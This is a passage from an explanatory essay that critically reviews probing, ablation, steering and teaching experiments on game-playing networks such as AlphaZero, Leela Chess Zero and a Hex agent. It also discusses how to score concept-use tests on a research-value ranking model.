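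They tested nine concepts that Hex players learn from strategy guides. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player fills the other, so the pieces are as good as connected. Six more concepts describe ways of connecting or blocking. The last two, dead cells and captured cells, concern where not to play. A dead cell can't affect the result no matter who fills it. A captured cell already belongs to one player in effect, because if the opponent plays there, that player can reply with a move that makes the cell dead.

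For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards. The negative examples contain the same pieces as the positive ones, but with the concept's pattern broken up, so a probe can't succeed by counting pieces. As a control, they also rearranged the cells of every board in the same fixed way. The shuffled boards carry the same information but mean nothing in Hex. They are a stricter baseline than random labels because their labels are still predictable in principle. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real boards and on the shuffled ones is called its selectivity.

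In the behavioral tests, the agent faced 100 boards for each concept. On the boards for the seven connecting and blocking concepts, the agent wins if it replies as the concept requires and loses otherwise. For dead and captured cells, the agent plays on and passes the test if it never fills the cell.

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven connecting and blocking concepts to win. Probes also detected most of the concepts with high selectivity, which was slightly higher when the pattern was already linked to the edges of the board and could decide the game at once. Probes detected these patterns best in the last layers, and patterns that would matter only later best in the middle layers. The probe results and the agent's behavior disagreed in three cases.

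During training, the agent began to get better at playing as a concept requires while probes still found little or no improvement in its network. Lovering and colleagues think the tree search discovers a concept first and the network learns it later by training on the search's moves. A probe of the network can therefore miss something that the whole system can do.

A ladder is a sequence of forced moves along an edge. Probes detected the two ladder concepts easily, but they did nearly as well on shuffled boards, possibly because patterns along the edges have few possible arrangements. Selectivity was therefore low, even though the agent passed the behavioral tests. Low selectivity here is a sign of an easy label and is weak evidence about what the network learned.

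**Dead and captured cells.** At the end of training, the agent still made pointless moves in about 25% of these tests. It may not have learned the two concepts fully, since the probes read them less well than the others. Training also gave it little reason to learn them. AlphaZero is rewarded for winning, however many moves the win takes, so a wasted move in a won position carries no penalty. From one such position, the agent took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Pass rates for the other concepts also fell when Lovering and colleagues removed the pressure to win immediately.

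In Hex, a dead cell provably can't change the result, so an agent can play extremely well while making little use of a concept that is certainly true of the game. Lovering and colleagues raise this as a problem for people who hope to learn concepts from machines, since a concept that helps a human may matter little to the agent's objective. Sample size, for example, may help a human judge research but matter little to a model trained on citations.

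### What a behavioral test can establish

A behavioral test of this kind is closer to a use check than to an outcome check, but it is neither. It changes the input and records the output without changing the activations. When the agent completes a bridge, we can't tell whether it relied on the direction that the probe found. Lovering and colleagues say that they ran no counterfactual study. They did not show, for instance, that the agent blunders on the same boards where the probe fails.

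The agent might also pass the tests of connecting and blocking by following a general rule to interrupt winning chains, since the opponent is about to complete one in all of these tests. Lovering and colleagues reply that pass rates differ between concepts, which a single rule wouldn't obviously explain, but they admit that the rates are similar. They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for having a concept.

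The rules of Hex, not the model, decide who wins in these tests. The researchers built each board so that the concept's recommended move wins. They therefore already knew that the concept was right, and the results are evidence only about the agent.

The equivalent test for a research-value model would be to write two versions of an abstract that differ only in whether they mention a software release, and see which the model ranks higher. If it consistently favored the same version over many pairs, that would be good evidence that the model responds to that information. It wouldn't confirm that a particular concept vector mediates the effect, or that releasing software makes research better.

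### A chess transformer on unfamiliar starting positions

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a chess-playing transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Its strength falls to near amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start of the game. The shuffle makes memorized openings useless, but the other rules stay the same.

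The six concepts that Lomasov and colleagues tested include control of the center and knight outposts, which are secure squares for a knight deep in the opponent's territory. The standard positions came from an existing collection of 1,500 that experts had labeled by strategic theme. For Chess960, they compiled 240 new positions, 40 per concept, labeled by strong players. They trained three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer model. The table gives the accuracy of the best kind, a sparse concept vector adapted from Schut and colleagues.

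| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Center control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
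| Pawn play in the center | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

Accuracy fell for every concept and every kind of probe when the test moved from standard chess to Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20%, but in percentage points it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 and reaches 10 in only four of the 18 comparisons. They conclude that the model relies on memorized patterns and lacks an abstract understanding of the concepts.

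The drop in accuracy shows only that a rule for reading a concept from the activations works less well on unfamiliar positions. The model may represent outposts through familiar arrangements of pieces, which would fit its weak play in Chess960. But the probe may instead have learned to detect something that happens to accompany outposts in the standard collection. If so, training a new probe on Chess960 positions should restore the accuracy. Retraining raised accuracy noticeably for only two concepts and lowered it for three, which seems to favor the paper's interpretation. However, the new probes had fewer than 200 training positions, about 32 of which showed the concept, so they might have done poorly whatever the network contained. The new positions could also be harder to classify.

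The results of the third kind of probe make the amount of data a concern. This probe, a small neural network, scored lowest on every concept even though it received the activations for the whole encoded position, including those the other two probes used. Its low scores therefore reflect the probe and its training rather than what the model had encoded.

Lomasov and colleagues also found that accuracy declined with depth, from about 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15. They describe the later layers as drifting toward "alien" representations. As with the fall in threats, the later layers might have dropped the concepts, refined them or stored them in another form. The early layers are close to the encoded board, so some of their high accuracy may come from the arrangement of the pieces rather than from what the model learned. Lomasov and colleagues report no score for an untrained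 network, which would help to test this.

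## Ablation and steering experiments: which concepts a network uses

Probes can read many concepts from game-playing networks. Ablation and steering are a more direct test of whether the networks use them.

### Concept amplification in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues used an intervention to test whether their concept vectors captured the intended concepts and whether those concepts influence AlphaZero's moves. They took positions from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess puzzles grouped by strategic theme, such as knight outposts, open files or recapturing. Each theme has 100 positions, each with a set of moves that count as solutions. They used 14 of the 15 themes, omitting one because its formatting was irregular.

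To find a vector for each theme, they first ran AlphaZero's search on every puzzle and recorded the line of play it preferred, along with a clearly worse line that the search had also explored. They then looked for a sparse vector $v$ whose inner product with the activations was at least as high at each step of the preferred line as at the same step of the worse one. The vectors met this condition 90–92% of the time on held-out lines, depending on the layer.

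To amplify a theme, they replaced the activations $z$ at one layer with

$$\tilde{z} = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\|z\|}{\|v\|}\,v,$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ controls the length of the added vector. They tried this at layers 18 and 19, before the network splits into its policy and value heads, and at layer 23, inside the policy head. They then took the policy head's most probable move, without any further search, and checked whether it was one of the solutions. If AlphaZero solved $A$ puzzles before the change and $\tilde{A}$ after it, the gain was $(\tilde{A} - A)/A$. An increase from 60 solved puzzles to 63 would be a gain of 5%.

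Schut and colleagues found that amplification can raise the number of solved puzzles, and that vectors that did better on the held-out lines produced larger gains. They plot the gains for different values of $\alpha$ but don't give the numbers in the text.

All of these themes came from human chess teaching. The new concepts that the grandmasters later studied came from AlphaZero's own games, and Schut and colleagues report no amplification test for them. Success with the human themes makes it somewhat more likely that the same method finds vectors AlphaZero uses. But an intervention would have been more informative for the new concepts, because nobody already knew that the positions in each one had something in common, as people did for the human themes. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues,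 2025), leaves the amplification test out of the main text.

### What the puzzle score measures

The share of puzzles solved depends on both which moves AlphaZero prefers and which moves are correct, so the amplification test mixes a check of whether the network uses a concept with a check of whether the concept favors correct moves.

The score is an incomplete test of whether the network uses the concept, because it doesn't reflect every change in the network's moves. If amplification replaces one wrong move with another, the score stays the same. If amplification corrects 20 puzzles and spoils 17, the score rises by three, the same as if it had corrected three and left the rest alone, even though 37 puzzles switched between right and wrong moves instead of three.

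A gain on knight-outpost puzzles also has two possible explanations. The vector may have made AlphaZero favor outposts, or it may have improved its play more generally. Either change would help it solve the puzzles, because the solutions are good moves that use an outpost. The second explanation is plausible because Schut and colleagues fitted each vector to separate lines that the search preferred from lines that it rejected, so the vector may partly encode "good for the player to move", whatever the theme.

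Two further tests would help separate these. Researchers could amplify the outpost vector on open-file puzzles, where a vector specific to outposts should help less. They could also amplify it in positions where occupying an outpost is a mistake. If AlphaZero then occupied the outpost more often and solved fewer puzzles, that would be strong evidence that the vector drives outpost play. Schut and colleagues report neither test. They also fitted each theme's vector to lines from the same 100 positions they tested it on, so some of the gain might not carry over to new puzzles.

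### A small push and a large reduction

The amplification formula does two things at once, which is easier to see after taking out the factor $1-\alpha$:

$$\tilde{z} = (1-\alpha)\left(z + \frac{\alpha\beta}{1-\alpha}\,\|z\|\,\hat{v}\right),$$

where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. The part in brackets is ordinary steering. The factor in front then shrinks all the activations. Schut and colleagues settled on $\beta = 0.01$, which gives the following values.

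| $\alpha$ | Length of the steering push, relative to $z$ | Factor applied to all activations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 0.1 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the activations shrink by half, while their direction turns by less than one degree.

The effect of the shrinking depends on the later layers. If those layers had no constant terms, halving every activation would halve every move's score and leave the top move unchanged. With constant terms, shrinking the activations gives the constants more influence relative to the activations, so the top move can change even if $v$ contributes nothing. A run with $\beta = 0$ would measure this effect alone. Schut and colleagues list nine settings of $\beta$, none of them zero.

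They chose $\beta$ using two randomly selected themes. At layer 23, the score was 59.42 for $\beta = 0.01$, 58.58 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 40.33 for $\beta = 2$. They conclude that the results are not very sensitive to $\beta$, which is fair for the small values. Two themes contain 200 puzzles, so the first two scores differ by fewer than two puzzles. But if making the vector ten times longer barely affects the score, the vector may be contributing little in that range, or its effect may have already leveled off.

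A push of 1% can still be large for individual activations. Layer 19 has 16,384 of them, so their typical size (root mean square) is $1/\sqrt{16{,}384}$, or 0.78%, of the length of the whole list. If the vector had a single nonzero entry, a 1% push would change that activation by 1.3 times its typical size. If the vector covered 100 activations evenly, each would change by about an eighth of its typical size. Schut and colleagues' method favors sparse vectors, so a push with a small total length may still have a strong effect.

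Schut and colleagues don't report a control with random vectors of the same length, either in their account of the amplification test or in the appendix on choosing $\beta$. They do use random vectors to select comparison positions for teaching a student network.

Without this control, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the theme, how much from the shrinking, and how much from picking the best of several settings. The missing control matters less here than in an ablation study, where random damage and a successful ablation can both lower performance. In this experiment performance rose, and random damage would usually lower it. Better-fitting vectors produced larger gains, which also supports the method, although those vectors may have come from themes where AlphaZero had more room to improve. The test is moderate evidence that AlphaZero's policy uses directions related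 to some human themes.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ran a fuller causal study on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero. They tested whether its policy network looks ahead to future moves when it runs without search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change those for one square and leave the others alone.

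They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a known best line of play. They kept those that Leela solved but a much smaller network found difficult, and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, then h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move, even though no piece lands there until the third move. (Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move.)

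Their first intervention was activation patching, which replaces some of the activations from one input with those from another. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the best move was no longer good. They chose alterations that had a large effect on Leela but little on the smaller network, which made simple rules of thumb a less likely explanation. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle but copied in the activations for a single square from the altered position.

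The effect of a patch is the fall it causes in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that Leela gives that move. Patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle, apart from the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves, lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

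The second intervention was on attention heads, which move information between positions in a transformer, here the squares of the board. Each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that set how much information each square takes from every other. One head in layer 12 often moved information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set the weight for that pair of squares to zero and, in a separate run, set the head's other 4,095 weights to zero.

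For the third intervention, they looked for heads whose weights match how a particular piece moves, and found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, except back to the square where the rook had started. This should hide the consequences of the move but not the move itself.

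| Intervention | Fall in log odds of the correct move | Control | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the third move's target square at layer 10 | 1.88 on average | Patch the most influential of 61 other squares | 0.55 on average |
| Set one attention weight to zero | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Set the other 4,095 weights in that head to zero | Much smaller |
| Block the heads that match the third move's piece | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | Block heads for other pieces, or block a random square | Little effect |

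The controls make these results convincing. In the second experiment, the control removes thousands of times as many weights as the main intervention, so general damage can't explain the difference. The third experiment changes the piece and the square separately, and the effect largely disappears in both cases. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe that predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network, so the future move can be read from the trained network. The interventions show that Leela's choice depends on information stored at that move's target square.

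The study also avoids the ambiguity in the amplification test. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so the correct move was always Leela's first choice. A fall in that move's log odds is therefore a change in what the model prefers. The same selection rules out an accuracy check, because a network that starts with every puzzle right cannot improve.

In 83% of the puzzles, the first and second moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. In the other 17%, most effects were weaker and one result was reversed, since setting the 4,095 other weights to zero did more harm than removing the single one. The head may have a different function in those positions. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some difficult positions, and they don't test whether it compares several lines of play. In *Understanding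 the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later identified more heads involved in look-ahead in the same network.

### A concept can matter without deciding the output

Leela's look-ahead sometimes finds the right move, but the network still plays another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's policy head to the activations of earlier layers to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the solution first but the final output did not.

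They repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these "forgotten" puzzles and found similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects. In one forgotten checkmate, setting the single attention weight to zero lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. That is a large change in log odds, but Leela would have played the wrong move either way, so a use check that recorded only the chosen move would have missed the effect.

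Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a preference for safe moves was displacing the solutions. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, while Leela's choice was usually a quiet move. To test this, they used Stockfish's formulas for king safety and threats. For each formula $c$, they calculated

$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big],$$

where $\pi(m)$ is the probability of move $m$, $s$ is the current position and $s_m$ is the position after the move. This is the change in the concept that Leela's move probabilities would produce on average. They then found the direction in the activations that raises $\Delta c$ fastest, and steered along it or against it.

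The strongest result came from steering at layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This steering raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%, and it recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues' experiment has several features that Schut and colleagues' test lacks. They chose the steering strength on half of the puzzles and measured the gain on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. They ran the same procedure with 50 random vectors, and the safety-related directions did substantially better. They also reported gains and losses separately, finding that at the best strength the network solved 519 more puzzles and failed 129 it had previously solved. The steering vector was half as long as the average activation vector at that layer, and they did not shrink the original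 activations.

The random vectors are a weaker control than they appear. Sandmann and colleagues chose each direction for its large effect on Leela's preference for safe moves, so steering along it was bound to change that preference, even if Leela stores nothing like Stockfish's threats score there. Very few random vectors would affect the output as much. Directions found in the same way for other concepts are a stricter control. Some of those also beat the random vectors, although the safety-related ones gave the largest and most consistent gains.

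With steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering did more than restore solutions that earlier layers had found and later layers had dropped. It may have made Leela more aggressive in general, which helps with puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safety influences Leela's moves, but it doesn't show that Leela would win more games without that preference.

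### Three ways an intervention can mislead

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated a single attention layer in a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and might teach it to cope with missing parts. They also found that some late layers lower the probability of the most likely next word. If an ablation makes that word less likely, those layers may lower its probability less, which would hide part of the ablation's effect.

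Suppose ablating reusability takes 10 points off a tool paper's score and a later layer adds 8 back. The use check records a 2-point drop, which is the net effect of the model losing the concept. To measure the 10 points that the concept contributes when the model runs normally, researchers can hold the later layers at their pre-ablation activations.

**Dormant pathways.** Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that an intervention can produce exactly the expected output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. A network with three activations is enough to show how. Let $r$ be 1 for tool papers and 0 for others, and let

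$$h = (r,\; 0,\; r), \qquad \text{score} = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The first activation carries reusability but doesn't affect the score. The second could affect the score but is always zero, so the third alone determines it. Suppose researchers pick the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't involve the third activation. A probe along $v$ separates tool papers from the rest perfectly. Ablating $v$ from a tool paper turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, and the score falls from 1 to 0. Adding the same amount of $v$ to a non-tool paper gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, and its score rises from 0 to 1. Ablation and steering both change the score just as they would if the network used $v$, even though it never uses this direction to score papers.

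Testing the parts separately exposes the problem. Ablating either activation alone does nothing, because the score doesn't depend on the first and the second is already zero. The intervention also gives the second activation values it never takes on real abstracts, which is another warning sign.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that by this standard even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply is partly persuasive, because a direction that really carries a concept may well include a part that has no effect on later layers, so finding such a part doesn't discredit the direction. Both sides still agree that an intervention is more trustworthy if it keeps activations within their normal range and if the part of the direction that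 affects later layers also carries the concept on real inputs.

**General damage.** In a ranking model, general damage can imitate a successful ablation quite closely, so the scoring has to allow for it.

### Scoring a use check on a ranking model

Suppose researchers have a research-value model that ranks 200 abstracts, 40 of which announce a reusable tool. They predict that ablating the reusability vector will lower the tool papers in the ranking. The simplest measure of the ablation's effect is how many of the 19,900 pairs of abstracts change order.

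Researchers often report a rank correlation as well. Kendall's $\tau$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of pairs. Sandmann and colleagues used it to compare the order of moves at each layer of Leela with the final order. If there are no ties and $k$ of $n$ pairs flip, then

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2k}{n},$$

so it contains the same information as the number of flips. If 995 of the 19,900 pairs flip, $\tau$ is 0.90.

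Neither figure shows which papers moved. The invented results below compare the reusability vector with random directions that cause equal disturbance. Before the ablation, the tool paper ranks higher in 4,800 of the 6,400 pairs of one tool paper and one other paper.

| Pairs that flip | Reusability vector | Random directions (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool paper falls below another paper | 800 | 240 |
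| Tool paper rises above another paper | 60 | 80 |
| Both are tool papers | 15 | 39 |
| Neither is a tool paper | 120 | 636 |
| All pairs | 995 | 995 |
| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The random directions have nothing to do with reusability and flip 5% of every kind of pair, but they make tool papers fall three times as often as rise. This happens because tool papers start out ahead in three quarters of the mixed pairs, so more of the flips lower them. A researcher who checked only whether tool papers tended to fall would get the predicted result even from an intervention that just disrupted the rankings at random. The useful measure is the net number of falls (falls minus rises), which is 740 for the reusability vector and 160 for the random directions.

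In a layer with 4,096 activations, a random direction carries on average only 1/4,096 of the variation between abstracts. Ablating it would barely change the ranking, so almost any concept vector would seem important by comparison. One solution is to change each abstract's activations by a random vector as long as the one the ablation removed. This tests whether the concept matters more than the size of the change would suggest. Another solution, used in the table, is to remove more random directions until as many pairs flip as when the concept is ablated. This tests whether the effect falls on the right papers.

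The number of random directions limits how strong the evidence can be. If the reusability vector were no different from 99 random controls, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of producing more net falls than all of them. With 50 controls, as in Sandmann and colleagues' experiment, the chance of this strongest possible result is 1 in 51. Random directions also can't rule out that a related concept is responsible for the effect. To test that, researchers need to ablate vectors for likely alternatives, such as the length of the abstract or whether its authors write software.

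In steering experiments, researchers should steer the model on only one paper in each pair. If the model scores each abstract separately and the layers after the intervention are close to linear, adding the same vector to the activations for every abstract raises every score by about the same amount and changes almost none of the pairwise rankings.

A citation model like Scientific Judge writes out its reasoning before it answers. If it samples its words at random, two runs on the same pair may disagree without any intervention. Researchers therefore need to count how many answers flip between unaltered runs, and compare the number that flip after ablation with that baseline.

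They should also record how strongly the model prefers one paper to the other, for example as log odds. Suppose that ablating reusability lowers the model's confidence in a tool paper from 95% to 70%. The model still prefers that paper, but the log odds fall from 2.9 to 0.8, a larger change than the average in Jenner and colleagues' patching experiment. Counting only reversed preferences would classify the concept as unused for that pair. Similarly, counting only Leela's chosen moves would have missed its look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles.

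## Teaching experiments: passing AlphaZero's concepts to a student network and to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the new concepts they found in AlphaZero by teaching them to an earlier version of the program and then to four grandmasters. They counted a lesson as successful if the learner chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. They reported no intervention on these concepts.

### Finding concepts without labels

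Unlike the human chess themes, the new concepts had no existing collection of puzzles, so Schut and colleagues began with positions from AlphaZero's own games. To find knowledge that AlphaZero had acquired late in training, they took two versions of the program, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of chess strength, and kept the positions where the two networks preferred different moves. A 75-point gap gives the stronger side an expected score of about 61%.

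As with the human themes, they looked for a sparse vector $v$ that separates the line AlphaZero's search preferred from worse ones, which the search rated lower or visited less often. This time they used several worse lines, branching off at different points. For each concept, they solved

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z^+_t \ge v \cdot z^-_{t,j} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}.$$

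Here $z^+_t$ is the list of activations at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z^-_{t,j}$ is the list at step $t$ of a worse line that branches off at step $j$. Minimizing $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, keeps $v$ sparse. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

These conditions are easy to meet. Schut and colleagues generally set the last branching point five steps before the end of the line, so a ten-step line gives around 50 inequalities. Layer 19 has 16,384 activations, so some vector will almost always satisfy all 50, whether or not the position contains an idea that recurs in other games.

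The conditions also take AlphaZero's preference as given. A line is "worse" if AlphaZero's search rates it lower, and the conditions don't require playing the position out to see who wins. If AlphaZero misjudges a position, the problem still has a solution, and the vector then represents something that contributed to the misjudgment.

### Teachability and novelty

To find out which vectors were more than accidents of one position, Schut and colleagues looked for each concept's prototypes, meaning other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They split these at random into a training set and a test set. The student was a checkpoint, a copy of AlphaZero saved partway through training. They measured what it knew by its overlap with the finished program:

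$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{test positions where student and teacher choose the same move}}{\text{all test positions}}$$

For each concept, the researchers chose the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2, so that the student could play chess but mostly disagreed with AlphaZero on these positions. They trained the student to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on the training prototypes, then measured the overlap again on the test prototypes. For example, if a student agreed with AlphaZero on 15 of 100 test positions before training and 45 afterward, the overlap would rise from 0.15 to 0.45.

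Any student might improve by copying a stronger player, so Schut and colleagues trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less on the concept's test positions. The students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, which suggests that part of what they learned was not specific to the concept. Students may simply learn more from prototypes than from random positions. Training on prototypes was also efficient, since 50 passes through a small set of them raised the overlap as much as 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play.

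This is good evidence that a concept's prototypes have something learnable in common, but it doesn't test whether AlphaZero uses the concept. The vector is used only to select the positions, and the student never receives it. AlphaZero could choose its moves in those positions through quite different directions in its activations.

The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues link this figure to the rule for choosing the student, so it doesn't measure how many concepts a student tried and failed to learn. A second filter, for novelty, removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

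The novelty filter compares the AlphaZero network's activations on positions from its own games with its activations on positions from games between human grandmasters. In layer 19, activations from 17,184 positions spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set of activations. They kept the vector only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions they used.

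A bad concept can pass this filter. If AlphaZero had a faulty habit that no grandmaster shared, the habit would probably be easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, so it would pass as novel.

### Useful because teachable

Schut and colleagues define concepts as useful for solving a task, but the task in their teachability test is to choose AlphaZero's move. They write of one example that "The concept is useful because it is teachable". They introduce the test by observing that not every concept improves an agent's level of play, but the test does not measure level of play. They could have measured it by having each student play a few thousand games before and after its lesson, but they report no such games.

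Knowledge distillation trains one network to match another's output, and researchers in that field routinely distinguish a student's agreement with its teacher from its accuracy. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) describes three independently trained models that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The weakest can agree with the best on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. Neither model learned anything from the best one, and the middle model agrees with it more because it is more accurate.

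The same paper trains another student on an independent teacher. If that student agrees with the first teacher as much as the first teacher's own student does, the agreement comes from general competence. Nobody seems to have tried this with AlphaZero's concepts. McGrath and colleagues found that separate training runs differed sharply on the Berlin defense. If training a student on a second AlphaZero raised the student's agreement with the first on a concept's prototypes, the concept would be less likely to be a quirk of one network.

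Whether a student becomes more accurate as it agrees more with its teacher depends on the setting. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between agreement and accuracy on small datasets when the teacher and student had the same design. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation. AlphaZero's students are closer to the first case, because they are earlier versions of their teacher and learn from few examples, so they probably did get better at chess.

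### Four grandmasters

The human study used the same approach. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, the players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held world championship titles of some kind. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts.

In the first phase, the grandmasters solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all, but about 24 to 32 different ones, because the second phase reused the puzzles from the first.

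An answer was correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues gave the fourth player's final score as 44% in the 2023 preprint, which would be 7 of 16. In the journal version, they gave it as 7 of 15 but still reported a gain of 6%.

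The total rose by 22 percentage points. If the 103 answers were independent and studying had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. The true gain could plausibly be between 4 and 40 points.

Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. The average is correct (11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts), but the standard error looks too small. Even the least spread-out set of changes that fits these results (five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three zeros and two losses of one) has a standard error of 0.32, which still puts the average 2.7 standard errors above zero. A cruder test that counts only rises and falls gives weaker evidence, because a split at least as uneven as eight to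 two would occur 11% of the time by chance. The scores probably rose for some reason other than luck, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

### What could have raised the scores

The puzzles used after the teaching had to differ from those used before it, because the players had seen the solutions to the first set. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, but with only four per concept in each phase, one set could easily have been harder by chance.

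Schut and colleagues describe no control group of human players, although they included a comparison with random positions for the student network. A control group matters here because the players may have learned what kind of move usually solves the puzzles. After studying a dozen solutions that looked unnatural, a grandmaster torn between an obvious move and a strange quiet one has a reason to pick the strange one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, but argue that players at this level search for such moves anyway. That is a fair point, though the same players scored 25% at the start.

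The study could have included a control without recruiting more grandmasters. A player with four concepts could have studied solutions for two of them and then solved new puzzles for all four. Equal gains on the studied and unstudied concepts would suggest priming or practice. One of the players, Kramnik, had already examined AlphaZero's games for McGrath and colleagues, so its style wasn't new to him.

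Even a gain in a controlled experiment might not come from learning a concept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king, and without it a later queen sacrifice would lose instead of working. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* argues that humans often know the idea in such a position but miss a critical move somewhere in the variations. On this view, the grandmasters fell short because they calculate less well than AlphaZero.

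The player who studied this concept went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. Schut and colleagues tentatively take this as a sign that people can learn the concept. They also concede that it may not be clear exactly what this puzzle shares with another prototype of the same concept, in which a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. "Improve your pieces quietly before an unusual sacrifice" describes both, but a grandmaster would already know that idea.

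### From agreement to accuracy

Even if these explanations are wrong and the grandmasters did learn to find AlphaZero's moves, whether they also learned to find better moves depends on how often AlphaZero's moves were right.

Let $a$ be the share of puzzles where a player chooses AlphaZero's move, $s$ the share where the player chooses the right move, and $e$ the share where AlphaZero is wrong. Assume that each puzzle has exactly one right move. When AlphaZero is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing, so $a$ and $s$ can differ only through the puzzles that AlphaZero gets wrong:

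$$|s - a| \le e.$$

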